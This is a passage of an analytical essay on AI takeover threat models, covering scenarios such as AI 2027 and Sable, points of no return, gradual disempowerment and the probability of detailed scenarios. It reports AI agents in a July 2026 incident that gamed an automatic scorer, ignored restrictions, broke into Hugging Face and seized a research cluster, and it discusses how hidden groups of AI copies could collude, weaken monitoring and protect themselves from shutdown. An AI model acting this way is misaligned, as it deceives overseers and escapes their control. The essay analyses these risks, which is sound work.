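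*AI 2027* bases its explanation on training instead. OpenBrain rewards Agent-4 mainly for succeeding at difficult tasks and can check its honesty in only a few areas, so Agent-4 comes to treat other rules the way a profit-minded chief executive treats regulations. Individual copies accept being shut down because it happens every day, but the copies as a group protect themselves as an organisation would. If that is right, the fact that the July agents ruined their own runs to help others offers little reassurance, because a group can preserve itself even when its individual members don't try to preserve themselves. *AI 2027* presents this account as a best guess and says that researchers have reached no consensus.

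Defenders of the Sable story argue more generally that companies want AI that keeps trying when a problem is hard, and that such a system will sooner or later consider getting around its safeguards, because that often works. Critics answer that a good problem-solver need not have one fixed goal for the world, and that developers can influence a model's goals at each stage of training. The July agents showed the persistence that the defenders describe, and ignored many restrictions. But they did so for the task in front of them, which fits the critics' view of goals. The step from pursuing a task in this way to having a lasting aim is the weakest part of Cotra's sequence.

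### Could they stay hidden?

The July agents were bad at hiding. Their traffic caused an outage, and the agents that later gained control of an OpenAI research cluster set off alarms almost immediately. Cotra thinks this was partly luck, because the agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer and hardly thought about people. She thinks that if the test's published description had mentioned human reviewers, the agents would probably have tried as hard to fool them. The same models can give sensible advice about a family quarrel, which takes a good understanding of how people think.

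The longer a hidden group operates, the more likely staff are to find it. If they have a 10% chance of finding it in any month, it has a 28% chance of lasting one year and an 8% chance of lasting two. If it interferes with monitoring well enough to halve the monthly chance, those figures rise to 54% and 29%. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how early the group can weaken the monitoring. Cotra agrees that slower progress would give people more opportunities to notice, but she doubts that doubling the time would necessarily be enough, because each new model could also make the group better at hiding.

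Some readers of her essay asked why companies don't run such tests on computers with no outside connection. Isolation would help with tests, and in the Sable story a few military laboratories stay out of reach because their networks are isolated. But it would help much less with the agents that write a company's software, because they are useful only if they can reach its systems. Ryan Greenblatt, another of the July investigators, expects rogue deployments to become easier as these agents write so much software so quickly that people cannot keep up.

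An AI may not need perfect secrecy to take over. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain catches Agent-4 within weeks, but Agent-4 still wins because the evidence is ambiguous and OpenBrain would lose a lot by stopping. This makes the scenario more believable at this step than a story in which thousands of agents go unnoticed for years.

A later story by the same group, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), makes stopping even harder. It gives OpenBrain two strong American competitors only a month behind and reconsiders whether Agent-4 would let the company shut it down.

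### Would the copies work together?

Large conspiracies among people usually fail because someone talks. If each of 1,000 agents independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of alerting the staff, there would be only a 37% chance that none of them did. But copies of one model tend to make the same choice in the same situation, so they are not independent. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, has pointed out that if a few companies each run a million copies of their best models, about ten minds will make almost all the important decisions.

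This similarity could help either side. If one copy would join a hidden group, most of the others probably would too, but if the model had been trained to report such a group, many copies might report it. In July, most of the agents that knew about the attack joined it. But one agent, which had started a series of experiments that depended on others risking their own tasks, decided the risk was too great when its own turn came.

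Different models might be more willing to expose one another, as Agent-3 partly does. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts the Dwarkesh Podcast, sees this as a reason to have many independently built models, including ones that anyone can download. Cotra values such models for research but thinks they will be too far behind the best models to keep them in check. In *AI 2027*, the Chinese system is the only one that understands what Agent-5 is doing, and it makes a deal with Agent-5 instead of warning anyone. The story depends on that deal, but warning people seems about as plausible, since a weaker system might gain more by helping them defeat a stronger one.

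A hidden group that recruits a newer, more capable model also has to make sure that the model will share its aims, which is the same alignment problem that the group's developers failed to solve. Agent-4 solves it with hundreds of thousands of very fast researchers, but Sable cannot solve it for years. The group Cotra describes would start with far fewer agents than OpenBrain has, and a new model might ignore its invitation or report it to the staff. The July agents did cooperate across two models, but both models came from the same company and were taking the same test.

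### Who would keep the power on?

AI systems need electricity, chips, cooling and repairs, all of which still depend on human workers. A system that killed those workers too early would soon stop running. The AI in each of the longer stories plans around this. Sable designs its pandemic so that it can choose whom to save, and it keeps enough people alive to run the infrastructure until robots can take over. Agent-5 has people build robot factories in special zones, which attract trillions of dollars of investment and produce a million robots a month by the end of 2028.

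The speed of that build-up is one of the boldest assumptions in *AI 2027*. The world economy now doubles in about 20 years, and even China's took most of a decade at its fastest. *AI 2027* estimates that a robot economy could double in about a year, partly because a car factory already produces its own weight in cars in less than a year. Even at this rate, a robot economy that began at 1% the size of the human economy would need almost seven years to match it. The build-up in the scenario is faster because the robots can buy what they need from human companies, so for several years people could still refuse to sell to them.

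This dependence protects people from extinction better than it protects them from losing control. Power-station workers might go to work as usual under a government whose every decision came from an AI adviser. A commenter on *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* (2026) suggested that AI systems would really own their resources once they had enough military power on their side to stop anyone from taking them. By that standard, AI systems trying to take over would need drones that obeyed them long before they needed their own chip factories. Governments could prevent this step by keeping people in charge of their weapons, but in *AI 2027* generals reluctantly give up that control because they believe China is doing the same.

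Drones that always obey could serve a human ruler just as well. One team of forecasters wrote a story in which a company's chief executive uses obedient AI to become dictator. Its members put the chance of this at between 2% and 20%, assuming that AI systems don't take over first. For everyone else, life under such a ruler could be as bad as life under Agent-5. But this outcome differs from an AI takeover because it requires AI that does what its owner wants, and the person in control could still change course, be overthrown or die.

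## Why can no one name the moment at which control is lost?

In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, proposed planning around the point of no return. This is the day when people working to reduce the danger can no longer reduce it significantly. He argued that people who ask when AI will take over usually have the wrong date in mind, because they picture AI systems in firm political control, ordering people about and monopolising force. The point of no return could come years before any such visible takeover. He had career plans in mind. On his view, a student who needs six years to qualify as a safety researcher will be too late if the point of no return comes in year four, even if AI systems take power only in year ten.

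Kokotajlo gives three examples. In the first, a developer still has a superhuman AI agent safely contained, but nobody knows how to align it, and there is too little time to convince rivals of the danger before they build and release their own. The takeover itself might take years, but nobody could prevent it. In the second, many weaker AI systems have spread through the economy and make so much money that political opposition defeats any attempt to slow them down. In the third, AI that is good only at persuasion has made public debate so tribal that no government or AI project will take a warning seriously.

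At the end of the post, Kokotajlo concedes that influence might disappear over several years and that the loss may already have begun. A critic in the comments thought this should have been the main point, and compared the problem to catching a falling ball. A one-kilogram ball gains 9.8 units of momentum every second, so a net that can stop 20 units can catch it during about the first two seconds of its fall, and a net twice as strong can catch it during about the first four. Nobody can work out the last moment to catch the ball without knowing which net is available.

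The critic also doubted that people's real influence would run out at any identifiable point. A pessimist could say that people lost some of it when OpenAI was founded, some in 1960 when Norbert Wiener did not give up his other work to focus on alignment, and some when the ancient Greeks failed to discover natural selection. A historian could record the date of a takeover, but any date for the point of no return would depend on the historian's assumptions about what people could have done.

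Kokotajlo replied that he had defined the point of no return relative to a particular group and its current influence, so it comes when the group has lost most of that influence. Another commenter defended the single date as a simplified model, like the last moment a rocket could still deflect an asteroid. But the commenter also noted that in an extreme sense of "could" there is never a point of no return, because someone could always sit down and type out the code for a safe superintelligence.

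Kokotajlo's main claim, that the last chance to prevent something comes before it happens, still holds whether that chance disappears in a day or over a decade. A plan that ignores this may come too late. But the critic is right that a date means little until someone specifies who should act, how, and to prevent which outcome. A proposal from Kokotajlo's own group shows why the outcome matters. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), he and five co-authors think people cannot prevent superintelligence but can still delay it, and they propose holding it off until 2040. So in their view there is still time to delay superintelligence, even though the chance to prevent it has passed or never existed.

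People can disagree about when control is lost even in a fictional story, where the author decides all the facts. *AI 2027* describes December 2027 as probably the last month in which people had a plausible chance of keeping control. A commenter on Gabriel Alfour's essay *AI Timelines and Points of no return* placed the turning point earlier, when the company's oversight committee clears the misaligned Agent-4. The commenter added that if nobody had caught Agent-4, the turning point would have come even earlier, perhaps when the company decided to devote too little computing power to alignment checks. The scenario and the commenter agree on every event in the story, so more information would not by itself settle the date. People who try to name one face four separate difficulties.

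### No single task makes the difference

Control can be lost in steps that are each too small to matter. Suppose a hospital buyer has 200 minutes a day to check the orders an AI agent wants to place. With 20 orders, the buyer can spend ten minutes on each, which is enough to compare prices and phone the ward. With 2,000 orders, the buyer has six seconds for each, which is enough to do little more than click a button. Somewhere in between, the check becomes a formality. But at 200 orders a day, one more order shortens each check by only about a third of a second, so nobody could say which order made the difference.

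*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists what a human reviewer needs in order to have real control: usable evidence, time to assess it, authority to intervene and a way to change the outcome. A reviewer can have more or less of each. The paper also expresses the general problem as a formula:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

C_AI stands for an AI system's capacity to do things with serious consequences, and C_control stands for people's capacity to evaluate, monitor, restrict and interrupt it. G is the gap between them at time t. If control failed whenever the gap reached some critical size, it would fail at an exact moment.

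But the paper presents the formula as a way of organising the question and does not establish a critical size for the gap. There is no common scale for capabilities and safeguards. Different dangers may need separate limits, since a good average could hide one missing safeguard. Reliability may also decline gradually. Even knowing whether the gap is growing would not show whether it is too large, because it can grow for years within a safe margin or may have been too large from the start without growing at all.

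### Nobody tries to stop the system

Control also depends on what would happen if people tried to use it, and they seldom try. In *Why did you pick this setup?*, Yudkowsky and Soares sketch a course of gradual progress in which the world crosses a threshold "on some Tuesday that starts out like any other". From that day, AI systems working together would succeed in cutting people out if they tried.

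On that Tuesday, the shops open and no system refuses an order. The only change is that the systems would now win a conflict with people, but no conflict takes place, so nobody notices. People would miss the threshold even if it were perfectly sharp, which makes this a different problem from the buyer's shrinking time. In the same way, rust can weaken a bridge until a full lorry would bring it down, but nobody finds out while only cars cross it.

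The same difficulty affects passive loss of control, because people can't see what would happen if they took their work back. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people might not detect small losses of control until they have already ceded their authority. It notes that Kulveit and colleagues, who described gradual disempowerment, list finding the critical thresholds as a research priority.

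Official procedures can make a loss of control harder to see. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a public register where people can contest AI decisions. They see their objections listed and apparently reviewed, but don't notice that the auditors are also AI systems and that almost no objection succeeds. The paper calls this "legitimacy laundering". A low success rate alone would not prove that people had lost control, since the decisions might be good. A better test would be to slip in decisions known to be wrong and count how many the auditors overturn.

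In 2026 the US Defense Department carried out a real withdrawal, though only from one company's AI. Anthropic had insisted on contract terms that barred the use of its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The department rejected the terms and labelled the company a supply-chain risk. In March, Fortune (2026) reported that President Trump had given the military six months to phase out Claude, which many military systems already used.

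Changing the model on a classified network takes minutes, but retraining the people who rely on it takes much longer, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* Some military users delayed the switch, as Air Force Times (2026) reported, and others prepared to return to Claude in the hope that the dispute would end. In September a senior official, Emil Michael, told reporters that the move was about 90% complete (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026) put the final withdrawal more than a month after the deadline.

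The department therefore learned that it could replace a major AI supplier in about seven months, even over the objections of some of its own staff. It learned much less about whether it could manage without AI, because it switched to other companies' models. Michael called the earlier reliance on a single model a mistake. Having several suppliers makes each one easier to drop, but it does not reduce dependence on AI, which may have been growing at the same time. One official told Vincent that staff now had to run every piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it in.

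### One holder can lose control while another keeps it

The moment at which control is lost also depends on whose control is meant. Chin and colleagues argue that one group can still have control of a situation after another has lost it. A power company's board may be unable to switch off the software that balances its grid, because the blackouts would bankrupt the company. The state could still order the shutdown, compensate customers and send in engineers. Conversely, a government may have no power over a system that runs on computers abroad, while the board of the company that owns it could stop it with one instruction.

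Control can be divided unevenly, as it was during the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI could have ended the agents' runs at any time but did not know what they were doing. Hugging Face knew that someone had broken in and could block the intruders, but could not switch them off. The question of whether "people" had control of the agents therefore had no single answer during the attack.

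In their dispute over Claude, the Defense Department and Anthropic disagreed about whose control was at stake. The department said it would not let a supplier "insert itself into the chain of command" by restricting lawful uses. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered that the restrictions covered broad areas of use, not operational decisions, according to Fortune. A contract term that limits what an AI system may do can protect the public's control while reducing the customer's.

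### People can stop the system but will not

*AI Timelines and Points of no return* distinguishes a hard point of no return from a soft one. After the hard point, AI systems can prevent people from switching them off. After the soft point, people could still switch them off in theory, but too little political will remains to do it. Alfour thinks the soft point is about as difficult to recover from as the hard one and will probably come first.

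One commenter offered a small example from 2025. OpenAI withdrew its model GPT-4o when it released GPT-5, then brought GPT-4o back for paying users because the public liked it. The model did nothing to prevent its removal, and OpenAI was technically able to keep it switched off.

Another commenter objected that political will comes and goes, so its absence today cannot be a point of no return. Voters might turn against AI after heavy job losses, or a Chinese leader might decide that development had to stop. Alfour replied that he meant the stage at which governments have become so captive that they have no independent will to govern. This answers the objection but makes the point much harder to recognise, because a government that refuses to act this year looks the same whether it will change its mind next year or never.

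Whether unwillingness to stop counts as losing control is also debatable. Someone who could leave a well-paid job but prefers the salary is still in control of where they work. The comparison is weaker when stopping would be ruinous. *Policy myopia* describes a "reversibility threshold", beyond which rebuilding human skills would cost so much that institutions would reasonably decline to do it. The threshold moves with the speed of AI progress, the depth of delegation and the distribution of the lost skills across institutions. As stopping becomes more expensive, unwillingness turns into something close to inability, but not at any exact price.

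### An invented firm

An invented example shows how these difficulties combine. A firm hands one more function to AI agents each quarter. Over time, the output it would lose by undoing all the handovers so far rises from 1 week's worth to 80. The board would give up to 10 weeks of output to get its authority back, and a regulator could force the firm to give up as many as 40.

| Quarter | Function handed over | Cost of undoing everything so far | Would the board pay? | Could the regulator impose it? |
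|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stock orders | 1 week | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Staff rotas | 2 weeks | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Supplier contracts | 5 weeks | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | Prices | 12 weeks | No | Yes |
| 5 | Hiring | 30 weeks | No | Yes |
| 6 | Accounts | 80 weeks | No | No |

Each function a company hands to AI agents makes the others harder to take back, because the functions depend on one another. To set prices by hand again, staff would need to know what the suppliers charge and why, but the agents negotiated the supply contracts, and the employees who used to negotiate them have left.

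The board loses practical control in the fourth quarter, and the regulator loses it in the sixth. No one would notice anything unusual in either quarter, because the agents obey every instruction, the new prices work well, and the minutes record another successful handover.

Handing over pricing took the board past its limit only because the firm had already handed over three other functions. If the firm had handed over pricing first, it might have needed only a week to take it back.

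The limits in the table are also not fixed, because they depend on how much output the directors are willing to lose. If a scandal made them willing to lose 15 weeks of output, they would regain practical control in the fourth quarter without any change to the software, then lose it again in the fifth. A sceptic could reasonably say that when the loss would be 12 weeks, the board still had control and chose not to use it. That is much harder to say at 80 weeks, because losing more than a year and a half of output would put most firms out of business.

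The regulator's 40 weeks might shrink too. The regulator could perhaps impose that loss on one firm while its customers bought elsewhere, but not on a whole industry at once, particularly if the firms supplied one another as they do in Critch's Production Web.

### What a rehearsed shutdown reveals

The board in this example does not have the table. In the third quarter, its managers guess that undoing everything would take three weeks, and nobody has a reason to check. Suppose the firm then switches off the agents at one warehouse for two days and has staff do their work. The staff discover that nobody knows whom to call at the main supplier and that the last rota made by a person is four months old. The managers raise their estimate to five weeks.

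If the firm had rehearsed every quarter, the board would now know that the time needed to go back had risen from 1 week to 2 and then to 5. It doubled the first time and grew by a factor of 2.5 the second. At a similar rate of growth, the next handover would bring it to between 10 and 12.5 weeks. The directors could therefore see in advance that handing over prices would probably take them to their limit or past it. They could refuse, or keep a few people setting prices by hand so that going back would take less time. The rehearsals may also reduce that time directly, because staff practise skills they would otherwise lose.

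Few organisations appear to know this much about their own systems. In a poll of more than 3,400 people who work in fields such as IT security and auditing, 56% did not know how long it would take to halt an AI system after a security incident, and 39% did not know whether their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding one, according to ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy*. Only 12% said that their organisation had such a process and tested it regularly, as ISACA reported in a separate article. Some respondents may not have known what their colleagues had prepared. But the poll asked about halting a system, which is easier than continuing to work without it. For example, a firm might be able to stop its purchasing agents in a minute but have no other way to buy what it needs.

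A rehearsal can also mislead. Two days are too short to show what happens when contracts expire, and one warehouse can borrow experienced staff from the others, which would be impossible if the whole firm stopped at once. More seriously, a misaligned agent could cooperate with a drill but resist a real shutdown. Rehearsals are therefore useful for measuring dependence, but they can't reliably show whether the world has passed Yudkowsky and Soares's Tuesday.

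### Does it matter that the boundary is blurred?

Two states can be clearly different even when the boundary between them is blurred. People can tell noon from midnight, although no particular minute turns day into night. Chin and colleagues make a similar point about groups of people. The field of mathematics includes a professor of mathematics and may or may not include a retired one, but the field still sets goals and reaches them.

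Loss of control has clear cases too. Andon Labs controls Luna, the AI shop manager it could dismiss tomorrow. In Christiano's story, people have lost control by the time machines disable the sensors and kill anyone who intervenes. In the invented firm, the directors might disagree about 12 weeks, since one might give up at 8 and another at 15, but they would all readily accept 1 week and refuse 80. They don't need to settle the disputed cases, because they can set a firm limit of five weeks, which leaves room for error in the estimate and in their resolve.

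The lack of a clear turning point does harm when people judge each step separately. The hospital buyer could always accept one more order, because doing so would shorten each check by only a fraction of a second. A manager who considers only the next handover may never find one worth refusing, so someone has to keep track of how much has been handed over in total.

Hidden facts are a more serious problem than vagueness because they can leave people confident that they are still in control when they are not, while vagueness leaves them unsure about borderline cases. A safety margin helps only if people have some idea of how far away the danger is, and nobody has a reliable way to measure that distance for AI systems that might resist human control.

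The speed of the change also matters. In the invented example, the time the board would lose rises from an acceptable 5 weeks to a hopeless 30 in two quarters. A historian could call that gradual and leave the exact date open, but a board that reviewed its AI systems once a year might miss the whole transition.

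## Does a scenario have to be specific to be credible?

Nobody can name the moment when people would lose control, so writers who want to explain the danger usually tell a story about how it could happen. They are criticised however much detail they include. If a writer warns that AI agents will make more and more of a company's decisions until nobody can take them back, a sceptic will ask which decisions, and why the directors don't just cancel the contract. If the writer answers with names, dates and a committee that votes 6–4, as in *AI 2027*, another sceptic will say that events never match such a precise prediction.

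Nobody can check a vague warning, because it leaves out the steps that might fail. A detailed story includes those steps, but any of them might not happen. In *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, Sotala (2018) concedes that critics are right to complain about all the specific details in the usual takeover story.

### Detail makes a story more convincing but less likely

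The complaint about detail relies on the conjunction rule, one of the simplest laws of probability. Two things cannot both happen more often than either of them happens:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

Adding a detail to a scenario can't make it more probable. For example, days when it rains and the train is late can't outnumber days when the train is late, because the first are all included in the second.

In a long series of experiments reported in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983) found that people easily break this rule. In the best-known experiment, they told 142 students about a woman called Linda, who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination, and asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. The second answer cannot be more probable, because every feminist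 bank teller is a bank teller, but 85% of the students chose it.

Tversky and Kahneman tried several other versions to rule out the possibility that the students took "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who was not a feminist. When they asked another group which description they would bet on to win $10, 56% still chose the longer one. Training in statistics helped, but 36% of a group of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses made the same mistake on a rating scale. The feminist detail fits Linda, and people seem to judge how well a description fits instead of how often it would be true.

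A detail in a story about the future can have the same effect by supplying a cause. In April 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked some students how likely it was that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people in 1983. They asked others how likely it was that an earthquake in California would cause such a flood that year. The average estimate was 2.2% for the flood and 3.1% for the flood caused by an earthquake, although an earthquake in California is only one of many possible causes.

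Professional forecasters did no better. At a forecasting congress in Istanbul that July, the researchers questioned 115 people, most of them analysts. One group gave an average chance of 0.14% that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group gave an average of 0.47% to a Russian invasion of Poland together with the same suspension. No forecaster saw both versions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the two averages cannot both be right. Tversky and Kahneman suspect that the forecasters started from the chance of a suspension after an invasion, which is fairly high, and that this raised their estimate of both events happening.

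Scenarios about AI are full of causal links that make them sound more believable. "A company keeps using a misaligned AI system" sounds a little unlikely, because the company seems careless. "A company keeps using a misaligned AI system because a Chinese competitor is two months behind" sounds much more believable, because the company has a motive. But the second sentence describes only some of the cases that the first one covers, so it can't be more likely. Readers who find a detailed scenario gripping therefore have reason to doubt their sense that it is likely.

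The conjunction rule shows only that a detailed story is no more likely than any of its parts, so it helps sceptics less than they sometimes suppose. The exact events of *AI 2027* will almost certainly not happen, but this is no evidence that people will keep control, because an equally detailed story in which they do would also be very improbable. The chance of losing control is the combined probability of all the stories that end that way, including those nobody has written.

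### Imagining an event can make it seem likelier

A story can also make an event seem more likely just by getting people to imagine it. Before the 1976 American presidential election, Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked some students to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Those who had imagined a Carter victory thought it more likely than the others did. Asking students to explain the victory as well made no further difference. In a second experiment, imagining a good season for a college football team raised students' expectations that the team would reach a major bowl game, but not their predictions of how many games it would win.

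Repeatedly imagining an event may increase its perceived plausibility more if the event arouses emotion. Szpunar and Schacter (2013), in *Get Real*, had 30 students imagine 90 meetings with people they knew, some pleasant, some unpleasant and some neutral. On the last day, the students imagined half of the meetings once and half four times, then rated each one's plausibility from 1 to 5. With repetition, the average rating rose from 2.27 to 2.77 for unpleasant meetings and from 2.47 to 2.81 for pleasant ones. For neutral meetings, the rise was too small to distinguish from chance.

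This was a small study of private encounters, and its findings may not apply to judgments about the fate of humanity. It also did not test whether the higher ratings were less accurate. After imagining the events once, the students had found the emotional ones less plausible than the neutral ones, and repetition removed the difference. Still, people who work on AI risk repeatedly imagine very unpleasant events, so they have reason to wonder how much of their confidence comes from the repetition.

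How easily people can imagine an event also affects how likely they think it is, according to Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (2012) in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*. When people try to imagine an event and find it hard, it can come to seem less likely. If this holds for AI scenarios, readers may overestimate the likelihood of a scheming machine and underestimate that of a slow handover of authority in which nothing dramatic happens.

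Detail can also make a scenario less credible when it includes probabilities. In 13 experiments, Karmarkar and Kupor (2022) found that people thought an outcome less likely after they learned the probability of each path that led to it. Each path is necessarily less likely than the outcome as a whole, and people seem to have lowered their estimates in response to these smaller numbers. So the same danger may seem too likely in a story without numbers and too unlikely in a careful table of its causes and their probabilities.

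Institutions can make similar mistakes. *The Rise of the Futurists* (Montgomery and Nelson, 2020) warns that planners tend to fix on one scenario, especially a frightening one, and neglect how likely it is. It cites the finding that 90% of the nuclear war scenarios RAND wrote in 1960 assumed a surprise attack on the United States, which was very unlikely. Preparing for such an attack meant keeping weapons ready to launch at short notice, which made an accidental war more likely. A government that imagined only an AI system's escape could likewise be unprepared for a system that gets beyond human control without needing to escape.

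But refusing to imagine unlikely events is also risky. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, American agencies did not act on warnings that someone might use aircraft as weapons, because they thought this highly unlikely. Montgomery and Nelson therefore recommend using several scenarios and keeping them close to what existing technology and organisations can do.

### Multiplying the steps

Suppose a scenario needs seven steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if all the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole scenario is 0.8 to the seventh power, or about 21%. So a scenario can be unlikely even when every step in it is likely. The result is also very sensitive to the estimates. It rises to about 48% if each step has a 90% chance, and falls to about 8% if each has a 70% chance.

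The best-known calculation of this type for AI is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report from the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith divided the argument for an AI catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and estimated the chance of each, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build, at a price they can afford, highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand how power works | 65% |
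| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of these systems seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

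Together these figures give about 5%. In May 2022, Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. He warns readers not to rely on the exact numbers. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate also moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

The table is still useful because people can see where they disagree with it. It is much easier now than in 2021 to argue that companies can build such systems and want to. If someone treats both points as settled, the probabilities of the other four premises multiply to about 10%. That is double the 2021 estimate, even if they haven't changed their mind about how hard alignment is.

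A common objection is that anyone can make a claim look improbable by dividing it into enough steps. *Multiple Stage Fallacy* illustrates this with a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to become the Republican candidate for president. He gave Trump at most a 50% chance at each, which made his overall chance at most about 2%. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the remaining two, but prediction markets put it at 75%.

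The early successes were evidence that Trump was a stronger candidate than Silver had assumed, so Silver should have given the later stages higher probabilities. People find it hard to make this adjustment in advance, because they have to imagine being surprised and then what they would believe afterwards. Trump also won enough delegates to avoid a fight at the party convention, so he never had to pass the last stage.

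Middling probabilities can also distort the total. If someone splits each of the seven steps above in two and, out of caution, still gives every step an 80% chance, the total falls from 21% to about 4%, although the scenario has not changed. Each half-step would need a probability of about 89% to keep the total the same, and many people feel overconfident assigning so many high probabilities. Eliezer Yudkowsky concludes that nobody should use the method.

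That goes too far. The multiplication is correct if the estimates are, and one surprising nomination is weak evidence against a method, since events with a 2% chance sometimes happen. Carlsmith also points out that using fewer steps can hide how many things have to go wrong. As a check, he rewrote his argument with three premises, gave them 65%, 35% and 20%, and again arrived at about 5%. He admits that this is not a strong test, because he was already used to thinking about the original six premises. A better test would give the short version to some people and the long version to others, as Tversky and Kahneman did with their forecasters.

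### Adding up the routes

Carlsmith describes his 5% estimate as a lower bound for catastrophes caused by power-seeking AI, because one could happen even if some of his premises were false. Sotala makes this idea central. He thinks most discussion has focused on one story, in which researchers build an AI system that becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over the world. Rejecting that story doesn't show that the world is safe, because each part of it could happen in other ways.

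An AI system doesn't have to escape to act freely. Its owners might release it to make money or because they trust it. So might criminals, people who think confining it is wrong, or a dying person who hopes it will find a cure. It might also stay officially confined. Sotala imagines a system that only advises a company. Its advice has never been wrong, so no employee will risk their job by going against it. The company keeps formal authority over every decision, as the directors do in the early stages of Critch's Production Web.

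The system might not need to be superintelligent if it were very good at hacking, manipulating people or designing biological weapons. How good it would have to be depends on how well the world can defend itself. It might also act before it was sure to win. If several misaligned systems existed, each might act early because another could act first. Sotala thinks such attempts could kill millions of people even if they all failed.

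Several possible routes to losing control can make that outcome much more likely than any single route does. If there are five independent routes and each has a 10% chance of happening, the chance of avoiding all five is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so the chance that at least one happens is about 41%. But if either all five happen or none does, the chance is only 10%.

Real routes are probably somewhere in between. Suppose all five require AI systems with badly misaligned aims, which has a 20% chance of happening, and that each route then has an independent 50% chance. Each route still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance of at least one is now about 19%. Most of Sotala's routes share a requirement like this. If alignment turned out to be easy, an AI system would have little reason to escape or to mislead the company it advised. But people could lose control passively, through competition, even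 if every system did what its owner wanted. Adding that route should therefore raise the overall chance of losing control more than adding another way to escape.

Listing routes can lead people to overestimate a risk, the opposite of the error that listing steps can cause. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*, a post by TFD, points out that small overestimates add up when someone counts many alternatives. If the true chance of each of the five independent routes were 5% instead of 10%, the total would be 23%, not 41%. TFD notes that people rarely do this calculation openly. They just say that there are many ways for things to go wrong, and the overestimate goes unnoticed.

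A good estimate has to account for both steps and routes, since most routes have several steps and many share some of them. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* gives a simple model in which a disaster happens if two conditions are both true or if a third is true. For example, an AI system might take over if it is misaligned and nobody is monitoring it, or if a government deliberately gives it command of the army. This takes more work than multiplying a single list of probabilities, but it makes it harder to get a very low or very high answer just by choosing how to set out the argument.

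### Can the end be predictable when the path is not?

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares agree that their story about the AI system Sable will not come true as written. In *Why did you pick this setup?*, they say that every detail is another chance for a story to be wrong, and that they cannot predict the order of future breakthroughs any better than the weather a month from now. But they argue that the ending is predictable because almost all paths lead to it. In their view, Sable had many options, and the book follows one more or less arbitrarily.

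A beginner playing chess against a grandmaster cannot predict the grandmaster's moves, and any particular sequence of moves is extremely unlikely. But the beginner can be almost certain of losing, because nearly all the games they might play end that way. So someone can be confident about an outcome while giving every detailed account of it a tiny probability, which is consistent with the conjunction rule.

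The comparison assumes that the stronger player wants to win. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, sets out their argument for this assumption. A chess engine behaves as if it wants to win because training selected moves that lead to winning, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to produce something similar in any AI system that learns to succeed at hard tasks. They also expect such a system's goals to differ from what its developers intended, much as evolution favoured people who had children but produced people who crave ice cream.

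Kraus answers that evolution had no engineers to stop it, test the results and make changes, but AI companies do. Kraus adds that these companies could use today's AI systems to help align later ones. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people could not tell good solutions from bad ones, and that a system clever enough to find a solution would be too dangerous to trust. Kraus thinks it is too early to rule out systems that are both useful for this work and safe.

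Skill decides almost everything in chess because both sides start with the same pieces, and neither can change the rules or ask for help. A grandmaster who started with only a king and a few pawns could lose to a fairly ordinary player. In a conflict with an AI, people start with the power stations, the armies and the off switch, and as Kraus puts it, intelligence is not the same as power. He thinks people could have stopped Sable at each obstacle it overcomes, for example by protecting the model file better or by having cheaper AI models read its messages for signs of trouble. Sable might also have to defeat billions of other AI agents. Yudkowsky and Soares expect those agents to side with one another against people, but that too depends on whether the agents are aligned.

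One argument for the comparison is that a superintelligent system might find moves that people don't know exist. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the conflict to a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern army. If the gap in capability were that large, the difference in starting positions might not matter much. But people would have more time to use their advantages if the gap opened slowly, and nobody knows how fast it will open.

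Kraus last asks what will happen before anyone builds such a system. In the story, Sable's developer does no serious safety testing, the world has no meaningful AI regulation, and nobody suspects an AI system of causing the plague. Kraus, writing in December 2025, thought this seriously implausible for a world in which AI had become as capable as Sable. So far, people have been more alert than the story's characters but less alert than Kraus's criticism suggests. Governments now test leading models, and outside investigators examined OpenAI's agents within weeks of the Hugging Face attack. But OpenAI did not connect the break-in with its own agents until four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

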